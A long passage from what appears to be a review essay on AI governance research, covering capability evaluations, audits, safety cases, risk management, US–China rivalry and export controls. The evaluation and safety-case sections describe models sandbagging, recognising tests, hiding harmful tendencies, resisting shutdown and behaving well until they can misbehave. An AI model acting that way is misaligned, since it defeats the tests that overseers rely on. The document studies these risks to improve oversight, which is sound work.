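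*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) focused on the risk of catastrophe rather than on AI developers' claims in general. It distinguished two kinds of test. A *dangerous capability evaluation* measures whether a model could do harmful things such as exploit software flaws, deceive people or help to build a weapon. An *alignment evaluation* measures whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting being shut down. The paper proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. It also recommended that governments require outside audits of highly capable models and of the developers' own risk assessments.

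Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included such tests in a proposal for regulation. Every frontier developer would assess its models for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to release them, and repeat the assessment when important new information appeared. Regulators would need a way to see what developers were doing and the power to punish violations or issue licences. The paper suggested a compute threshold as an initial way to identify the models to regulate. Hooker, who later criticised such thresholds, was a co-author, though not every author endorsed everything in the paper.

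*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 practices that laboratories might adopt. On average, 85.2 per cent agreed that laboratories should adopt a given practice. Agreement reached 98 per cent for five of them: risk assessments before release, dangerous capability evaluations, third-party audits, restrictions on how people use a model, and red-teaming. Each of these five averaged at least 1.76 on a scale from −2 to 2, so about three-quarters or more of the respondents must have given it the highest rating.

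Laboratory staff agreed more than academics and civil society did. They may have understood the dangers better or expected to control the details. The survey measured how much experts wanted these practices, not whether the practices prevent harm. As with compute, some of the growing interest came from the same few people. Anderljung, Shahar Avin and Jade Leung helped write the 2020 report and both 2023 papers.

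### From a test score to a decision

To use a test score to decide whether to release a model, people have to infer the model's abilities from the score, the amount of risk from those abilities, and what to do from the risk. Each inference can be wrong even if the test ran perfectly.

A low score may mean that the testers did not draw out what the model could do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker software tools than its later users will have. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries five times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who tries 200 times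 has a 98 per cent chance.

High scores can also be hard to interpret. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the score shows only that its ability exceeds the hardest tasks, not by how much. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could see a model approaching a dangerous level of ability. Writing harder tasks helps for a while, but realistic ones are slow and expensive to run, especially if they need many qualified human participants.

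Tests can also miss rare failures. If one request in a million makes a model behave disastrously, 10,000 test requests have about a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a hundred million requests from users would include about a hundred.

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to tell testing from ordinary use among nine dangerous capabilities. Running more tests reduces random error, but it does not solve this problem, because the model may recognise every test. It could hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or hide a harmful tendency by behaving well.

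Testers can partly address sandbagging by training a copy of the model on worked examples of the task. If the copy still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This method is much less useful for testing a model's tendencies, because training changes the behaviour that testers want to observe. Shevlane and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually examine how a model represents its goals internally, so that judgements would not depend on behaviour alone.

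The next step, inferring risk from ability, requires information about the world outside the model. Suppose that a model raises a criminal group's chance of breaking into a hospital network from 1 to 3 per cent. If a hundred groups try each year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to three. If two groups try, it rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The model's test score would be the same in both cases. Ziosi and colleagues therefore write that capability tests alone cannot measure risk, which depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm.

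Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left two kinds of risk out of these tests. The first is structural risk, which depends mostly on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, and includes much of what worried Dafoe, such as weaker nuclear deterrence. The second is harm from systems that do important jobs badly, as Robodebt did. A model could therefore pass every test for extreme risk and still contribute to either kind of harm.

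Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion flight hours. Leading AI developers mostly set their own limits, and express them as capabilities instead of probabilities of harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that Meta used its thresholds mainly to decide when to withhold a model or stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI linked theirs to particular safety and security measures. Two companies could therefore get the same evaluation result and respond quite differently.

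Commercial pressure affects this last step most. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to promise customers or investors that a model would be ready by a particular date, since a worrying result should delay the release. They also feared that sharing results could make rivals hurry, because a model that scores high for dangerous abilities is often powerful in general. Even an honest decision about public release can come too late if employees have already used the model for months. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release.

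### What an auditor can see

A developer that tests its own model knows it best but also has the most to gain from a good result. Outside auditors reduce that conflict of interest, but their access limits what they can conclude. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that seeing only a model's outputs is not enough. Auditors may also need information about its training data and how people will use it, and sometimes access to its internal workings. Studies cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that output-only testing detects too few of a model's risks.

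*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the strengths of black-box tests. It notes that they work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system would actually respond. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that a rigorous audit needs more.

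How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check whether a recruitment system treats men and women alike, an auditor can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers. To check that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the auditor should also try training it to perform the task, which usually requires more than an ordinary user's access. A regulator could therefore set the access according to the claim instead of fixing one level for every audit.

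Deeper access creates a problem of trust on both sides. The developer fears losing its model or trade secrets. The auditor may want to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. Reuel and colleagues' secure hardware might protect the model, but Ziosi and colleagues say researchers have barely explored how to protect both parties at once.

Access also does nothing to make an auditor independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Financial auditing has long had similar conflicts of interest. The remedies they collect include:

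- paying for audits from a public or pooled fund;
- having the regulator keep a list of auditors and rotate them between companies;
- giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings;
- protecting evaluators who act in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts.

These remedies matter for Amodei's proposal that companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Such evaluators could study a model during training without the company sending its weights anywhere, and they might learn about internal use that a test before release would miss. But they would depend on the company for information and work alongside its staff every day. They would have little independence if the company could choose them, dismiss them or veto their reports.

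Brundage and colleagues foresaw that the word "audit" could cover very different arrangements, from an independent body with government power to impose penalties to an internal review that the company publishes in part. Official guidance has since gone further than the task force they asked for. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) and an American risk-management profile for generative AI (2024) both provide for independent outside assessors under specified conditions. Researchers still disagree about the methods and scope of such assessments, and about how far companies should publish the results and act on them.

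### A safety case for one risk

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why good test results show that the system is safe, rather than leaving the reader to work it out. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics of traditional product design rules complained that companies could follow every rule without thinking through how their own system might fail.

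Two papers adapted the safety case to AI in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, classified the arguments a developer could use. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, described how a safety case would inform a decision. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator decides, assuming the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

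The earlier example of a company that says its model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen shows how the parts fit together.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the model, open to anyone with an account, for one year |
| Claim | The model does not make it meaningfully easier for an amateur to produce a dangerous pathogen |
| Argument | An amateur would need help with certain difficult tasks, and a model that fails at easier substitutes for them will also fail at the real ones |
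| Evidence | Specialists identified the tasks, testers trained a copy of the model to perform the substitutes and it still failed, and an outside team repeated the tests |
| Assumption that would defeat the case | The testers are about as good as any determined user at finding ways to get help from the model |

Clymer and colleagues call this an *inability argument*. Its great advantage is that it does not rely on safeguards. If the model really cannot help, a user who bypasses its filters gains nothing, and neither does a thief who copies it.

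The assumption in the last row is the weakest part. No test team will think of every strategy, and after release thousands of people may write software that helps a model carry out longer tasks or check its own work. Buhl and colleagues suggest a safety margin, which in their sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case. The margin is based on a forecast, and an unexpected advance like step-by-step prompting could exceed it within a week.

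As another safeguard, Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers read a *risk case* alongside the safety case. In it, an opposing team would argue that the system is dangerous, much like a prosecutor. In this example, the team might look for a task that the specialists had left off their list, or show that the substitutes were harder than the real tasks. This helps more with errors of reasoning than with gaps in the specialists' knowledge of biology, which the opposing team may share.

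A developer could also state its claim as a number. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A system would have to run for about 30 million years without such an event before observation alone could give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below that limit. The developer would therefore have to calculate the risk from a model of the steps to disaster, with an estimate for each step, and a mistake about one step could make the result wrong by a factor of a thousand.

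The inability argument stops working when a model passes the tests. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move to three other kinds of argument as systems become more powerful:

- *Control.* The model could cause a disaster, but monitoring, restrictions or other measures prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness.* The model could cause a disaster despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
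- *Deference.* The system is too complex for people to judge, but AI advisers that have earned trust say that it is safe.

Arguments based on control, trustworthiness or deference are each harder to support than arguments based on inability. A control argument that relied only on a model's refusals would be weak at present. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others. A trustworthiness argument has to rule out that the model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues think this will probably take fundamental advances in research. Deference has the same problem because it requires a trustworthy adviser. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether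 they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

Safety cases are therefore most convincing for models that are too weak to be very dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), one of the first detailed templates, also uses an inability argument, arguing that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

Interest in safety cases has grown faster than the evidence that they can show a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that two major international documents on AI safety take their definition of a safety case from these 2024 papers, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. It also finds that safety cases for AI alignment differ significantly from established practice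 in the industries the idea came from. A good record in nuclear power or aviation would therefore not automatically carry over to AI.

### From single tests to management systems

By 2026 some researchers were asking about everything a company does before and after a test. Reuel and colleagues' 2024 catalogue covered six capacities, including assessment and access. Ziosi and colleagues' April 2026 catalogue instead follows the stages of *risk management*, the process many industries use to identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. A company plans by deciding what it wants to protect and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each harm is, evaluates whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not. Evaluations and audits mostly belong to the analysis stage.

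Ziosi and colleagues label 38 of the catalogue's 39 open problems by type. Some lack a scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because AI does not fit established risk management, or because AI companies depart from it. The rest of the labelled problems are failures to apply accepted methods.

| Stage | No consensus | Poor fit with risk management | Poor application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
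| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5, including one without a label |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 12 | 39 |

Only eight of the problems are mainly scientific, and five of those are in the stage that contains the tests. Research on better evaluations therefore targets a real gap, but it would not address most of the problems on the list. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that people understand too poorly to describe, so the totals do not show which stage is in the worst condition.

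The 39 entries also name who should work on each problem. Developers appear in 37 of them, usually with researchers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. The two exceptions concern how to write legal categories that companies cannot game and how to secure independent outside assessment. Developers are a sensible choice because they have the models, the data and much of the expertise, but including them so often makes progress on nearly every problem depend partly on companies that may prefer some answers to others. For example, regulators who want an acceptable level of risk that is comparable across companies will probably have to set it themselves.

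*Marginal risk* shows that a series of separate tests can miss a gradual increase in risk. Many developers ask how much risk a new model adds compared with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model were allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases could all pass while risk rose to 2.6 times its original level. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. Ziosi and colleagues found no baseline that all companies share, and note that comparisons with competitors' models could make the problem worse.

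Risks also add up within a single model. If a company accepts ten independent risks of 1 per cent each, the chance that at least one leads to harm is almost 10 per cent. In their frameworks, companies usually judge each risk separately and write little about the total. Adding risks up is hard when one is an economic loss and another is a violation of someone's rights, but a company that ignores the total is treating each risk as if it were the only one.

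The management view also covers what happens after release. In other industries, engineers compare their predictions with what later happens and correct their methods. AI companies publish only limited information about how people use their models, and mandatory reporting of serious incidents is concentrated in the EU. Elsewhere, reporting is mostly voluntary, so databases contain too many widely publicised cases of misuse and too few failures by developers. Only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible response. Without better records, nobody can tell whether the companies' earlier risk assessments were right.

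Some of this has entered official guidance. The EU's code calls on companies to explain in writing why they are releasing a model, to monitor it afterwards, and to leave a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues say that companies' own thresholds often have no such margin. They do not propose solutions, and they leave out security and the processes for communicating, reviewing and recording risks, so even this much wider list does not cover a whole management system.

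### Whether imperfect checks are better than none

Critics have long said that safety cases create a false sense of security because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases were meant for mature technologies and are less useful when risks are numerous, vague or hard to model. Barnard and Robertson had a similar worry about tests that developers learn to game.

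Supporters can reply that a check can be useful without proving safety. A written argument gives critics a specific assumption to attack, and a failed test gives employees, directors or a regulator a reason to stop a release. Publishing limits in advance also makes it more embarrassing for a company to ignore them, though embarrassment is a weak deterrent when a rival is about to release a better model.

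Either side can be right, depending on what companies do after a model passes. Suppose that ten of every hundred models are dangerous and a test catches seven of those ten. If companies withhold the models that fail, three dangerous ones reach the public instead of ten. But if companies also drop other precautions once a model passes, and each of the three then does four times as much damage, the total harm is 20 per cent higher than with no test.

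The objection that checks give false assurance is strongest when they replace other precautions, and weakest when they only add a reason to stop. Shevlane and colleagues' plan for gradual release fits this conclusion, because a mistaken pass does less damage if the developer begins with a small number of users, watches what happens and widens access as evidence accumulates. Under their plan, the developer must also be willing to withdraw a model that has become popular.

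The value of a safety case also depends on whether reviewers notice bad arguments. Researchers could test this by inserting errors into safety cases and counting how many each reviewer catches. They could compare reviewers paid by the developer with independent ones, and see whether reading a risk case helps them catch more. This would be cheaper and quicker than waiting to see whether companies with safety cases have fewer disasters.

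The effect of any check depends on who bears the burden of proof. Most uncertain cases will go ahead if a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, but not if the developer must show that the model is safe, as Buhl and colleagues assume. A strict legal requirement for developers to show safety would allow models for which an inability argument still works, and stop those that need a trustworthiness argument until researchers learn how to make one. For the most powerful systems, it could have much the same effect as the halt that Barnett and Scher want, at least in the countries that enforced it.

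## How to treat rivalry between the United States and China

An American rule that blocked models whose safety is uncertain would not stop Chinese developers from building them. Some researchers see this as a reason to keep American rules light, and others as a reason to seek the same rules in both countries. The agendas differ on this partly because relations between the two governments changed so much while researchers were writing them.

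### How the questions changed

In 2018 Dafoe described a race between states as something they might still avoid, and asked what could start one. A "Sputnik moment" might alarm the public, or scientists might alarm a leader, as Einstein and Szilard did when they wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. He thought AlphaGo, a program that beat the best players of the board game Go, was the nearest thing to a Sputnik moment so far, and that it had mostly affected people in countries where the game is popular, such as China, Japan and South Korea.

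Dafoe also asked how much China gained from being able to direct a large economy, collect and share its citizens' data, and exclude foreign competitors. He judged that relations between China and the West were "relatively cooperative" compared with other arms races, and counted this in favour of an agreement. But relations could be more cooperative than in the Cold War, the obvious comparison, and still be poor, and Dafoe himself mentioned the trade war that had just begun.

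In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), also from Oxford, Jeffrey Ding tried to measure China's advantages by scoring both countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. He gave China 17 points to America's 33, with China ahead only on access to data. An index like this depends heavily on how its author weights the parts, but it gave readers a reason to doubt that China was about to overtake the United States. Ding also described Chinese debates about AI ethics and safety, which many foreigners assumed did not exist.

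Another 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that talk of a race could do harm even if none was under way, because it could make governments less willing to talk to each other and more willing to cut corners. Dafoe cited the paper when he asked how far policymakers already thought in terms of a race.

By 2021 the questions had become narrower. Anderljung's project on chips was about how the United States and its allies should use China's dependence on imports. The export controls of October 2022 partly settled that question. Barnard and Robertson then made China a separate theme in their list and asked whether Chinese chip makers could catch up.

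In 2025 Barnett and Scher asked separate sets of questions about how to secure an American lead, how to measure it, and how a national project to build superintelligence would end. The last set matters because a lead in AI does not automatically give a country lasting control over its rivals. The questions reflect what Barnett and Scher expected the American government to try, not what they wanted it to do.

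Some of these questions had appeared in 2018, when Dafoe asked whether a leading team could keep its lead by closing off its research, and whether one racer could "stabilize" the world alone without risking catastrophe. By 2025 the questions were more detailed and explicitly about how the United States could stay ahead.

### A contest to win or a danger to reduce

People who see the rivalry as a contest think the United States should try to build the most powerful AI before China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind this view before arguing against it:

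1. Developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not can dominate them.
3. The other countries' security and prosperity therefore depend on which country gets there first.
4. Some other country is racing, or probably will.

The best argument for the contest view is that American restraint would give away the lead without removing the danger if a dictatorship would race regardless. Supporters add that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing development would also slow safety research. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the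 United States and its allies win the AI race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the race itself is the danger and is bad even for the likely winner. They describe the contest view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column below shows their numbers, though they say only the order matters. The right-hand column shows illustrative numbers for a world in which racing also endangers the country that races.

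| | Usual dilemma | Racing endangers the racer too |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

In the usual dilemma, a country does better to race whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). In the right-hand column, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 instead of 2), and to race only if its rival races (−1 instead of −2). If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one half.

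With these numbers, each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival's choice. This supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, because a speech about winning could persuade the rival to race.

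Misaligned AI is only one reason to favor the right-hand column. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other possible catastrophes, including a preventive war by a country that fears losing and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one still has to consider the others. But if all of them turned out to be small, the usual dilemma would apply again. Much of the disagreement about how to treat China therefore comes from different views of how dangerous the technology is.

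### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments can also treat the rivalry as a constraint, something they can plan around but can neither end nor win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most developed plan of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the halt, and nobody could verify compliance. They also reject a secret weapon project in the American desert because satellites would easily spot it.

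Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has five steps:

1. A state with the only superintelligence might be able to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival, for example by finding its submarines or shooting down its missiles.
2. Such a project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the builders keep control, the other states are at their mercy. If they lose control, everyone is in danger.
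3. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.
4. They also have the means. They could steal plans, bribe insiders to corrupt training data, attack cooling systems through computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre for protection could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
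5. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying, so no state makes an open bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists but that governments have to maintain it. They recommend that each side make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and that countries build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help a state tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and so avoid attacking the wrong one. The standoff is meant to allow time for inspections and other forms of openness, not to last for decades.

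The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what a country loses if it fails. A country that launches a nuclear attack and fails to disarm its enemy may lose its cities, whereas a country whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only a data centre and some time. Suppose a government values world dominance at 1,000 billion dollars, a failed project costs it 100 billion, and it expects a 90 per cent chance of sabotage. The attempt still has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rivals can threaten other assets too, but each such threat brings the two sides closer to an ordinary war.

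It is also hard to say what would justify an attack, because a training run becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists defining these thresholds among its "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution. Its recommendations also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but they recommend some attacks because the damage looks like ordinary computer faults. Sabotage would not deter a government that took it for an ordinary fault, and a government that suspected sabotage might retaliate after a real fault.

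Barnett and Scher worry that such a standoff might not last long, because rivals might be unable to monitor and disrupt AI projects that need far fewer chips than today's.

The plan is more persuasive on threats that both governments share. To protect itself, the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and later paid to secure loose uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could likewise encourage China to keep track of its AI chips, because neither government wants terrorists to have them. This is the best argument for treating the rivalry as a constraint, because such cooperation doesn't require the two governments to trust each other or either one to win.

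Hendrycks and colleagues also have a practical reason for securing model weights against terrorists but not against the most capable foreign intelligence services. Trying to keep those services out could take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Someone whose main aim was to keep an American lead would struggle to accept that much exposure to Chinese spying.

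### How far behind China is

The value of a lead depends on its size. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between 4 and 14 months. ChinaTalk's estimate in December, six to seven months, suggests that the gap had neither closed nor grown much during the year. Epoch AI's figure leaves out models that companies keep for their own use, because outsiders can't test them. It may also overstate the abilities of models trained for the tests.

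A seven-month lead leaves little time for safety work. If the final tests of a powerful system took six months, as in the earlier example of a leader with time to spare, an American developer would have only one month of its lead left to fix any problems. Supporters of the contest view can reply that the lead should therefore be longer, while those who want to reduce the danger see a reason not to rely on a lead at all.

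China seems to be much further behind in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending American policy and gave no measurements.

China can be years behind the United States in chips but only months behind in models because matching an existing model takes less compute than developing it first. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, a developer that matches a model seven months later needs only about a half to a quarter of the compute used for the original. Chinese companies can also learn from American models, and until recently they could rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

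### What export controls have and have not done

The controls have changed repeatedly since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. By the autumn of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China anywhere in the world.

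These rules covered chips but generally not their use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that renting out computing power fell outside the controls, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on a chip in Malaysia that nobody could legally sell to it.

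In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set out to close this gap. BIS (2026) said that the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, with these main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from certain other countries, including Russia and Iran.
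- The limit can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if the data centre starts to serve such customers.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil join the countries that need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.
- The AI Diffusion Rule formally ends.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) passes on an estimate from the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. For 16-bit operations, it comes to

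*12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷*

A customer who rented exactly that much and ran it at 40 per cent of full speed could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-R1 (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations) in roughly four months. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The limit should therefore prevent the largest training runs, but it allows smaller models and a good deal of research.

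A company might try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. This should catch a single training run split between sites, but may miss unrelated experiments. Enforcement depends on data centre operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

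The rule is too new to judge its effect, and it may not last in its present form. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

The earlier controls kept Nvidia's best chips off the legal Chinese market. In November 2026 the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second tier. The controls did not keep Chinese models years behind American ones. Without the controls, China might have caught up or gone ahead, but no one can observe that alternative, and frequent policy changes make it hard to link any change in the gap to a particular rule.

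Anderljung guessed in 2021 that heavy pressure would push China to build its own chip industry, and there is some evidence for this. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips. But China was already subsidising chip makers before 2022, so his remark does not show that the controls caused the investment.

Controls also risk retaliation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule. China had suspended its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals with important industrial uses, but the suspension was due to expire the same month. Barnard and Robertson's question about whether China could use raw materials to win looser controls now had practical importance.

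### China's safety policy and the dialogue of 2026

The intentions of China's leaders matter to all three views. The case for competing is stronger if they would race regardless of what the United States does, while mutual restraint is more likely if they are really concerned about safety.

Some Chinese scientists and officials share the concerns in the Western agendas. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former technology executive Zhang Ya-Qin and other Chinese experts met Western colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in Beijing. They signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September a Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists loss of human control over AI among its risks. The framework is not binding, and neither document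 shows what Chinese companies would do if safety measures made them lose market share. But both are evidence against the assumption that only Western governments would be interested in a safety agreement.

The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed them in September 2026 through their trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the Commerce Ministry calling the September talks the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

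In a speech a little over a week before the next summit, Bessent said that a direct channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could be useful even between rivals, since a better way to detect a dangerous model does not necessarily help anyone build one.

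Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account was more general and promised greater cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding appears to extend that principle to other forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The governments would also have to decide which operations count as major.

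The agreement came three days after the Bureau released its rule on rented chips, and Bessent said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. These events fit the view of rivalry as a constraint fairly well, because the two governments kept talking about shared dangers while one tightened its controls. They do not show that either government is willing to build AI more slowly. The incident channel will provide better evidence if one side ever uses it, because promptly warning a rival about a serious failure would mean admitting weakness.

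## Whether international agreements on AI can be designed and verified

A government's promise to keep people in charge of its military AI, or to stay below a compute limit, does little to reassure rivals who cannot check it. Researchers have worked on this problem since the first agenda. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the advocacy newsletter amodo, dates the field of AI verification to a paper that appeared a month before GPT-3, apparently the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. Two years earlier, Dafoe had named easy verification as one of the conditions for an agreement between states.

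### Six conditions for cooperation

Dafoe lists norms, non-binding agreements, treaties and institutions as the ways out of an AI race, in order of increasing formality. A norm can arise without a signed agreement, but it tends to be crude. A treaty can specify what counts as a violation, which makes it harder to negotiate. In his account, states often begin with norms, then make weak treaties between a few countries, and build institutions last.

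He conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI if:

1. they see a strong shared interest in an agreement;
2. they trust one another in other matters;
3. they agree on what compliance means, which is easier if the rule is simple;
4. anyone can verify compliance easily and quickly;
5. a state would not lose much if others cheated, for example because a cheat would need a long time to gain an advantage;
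6. cheating otherwise brings little benefit.

Dafoe judged that AI compared poorly with other fields on agreed rules, verification, the danger from cheating and the temptation to cheat. He thought it might compare better on shared interest if governments came to fear that an unrestricted race threatened humanity's survival and to expect great benefits from cooperation. He also thought it did fairly well on trust, given relations between China and the West at the time. He hoped that engineers would find ways to make verification easier and cheating less dangerous.

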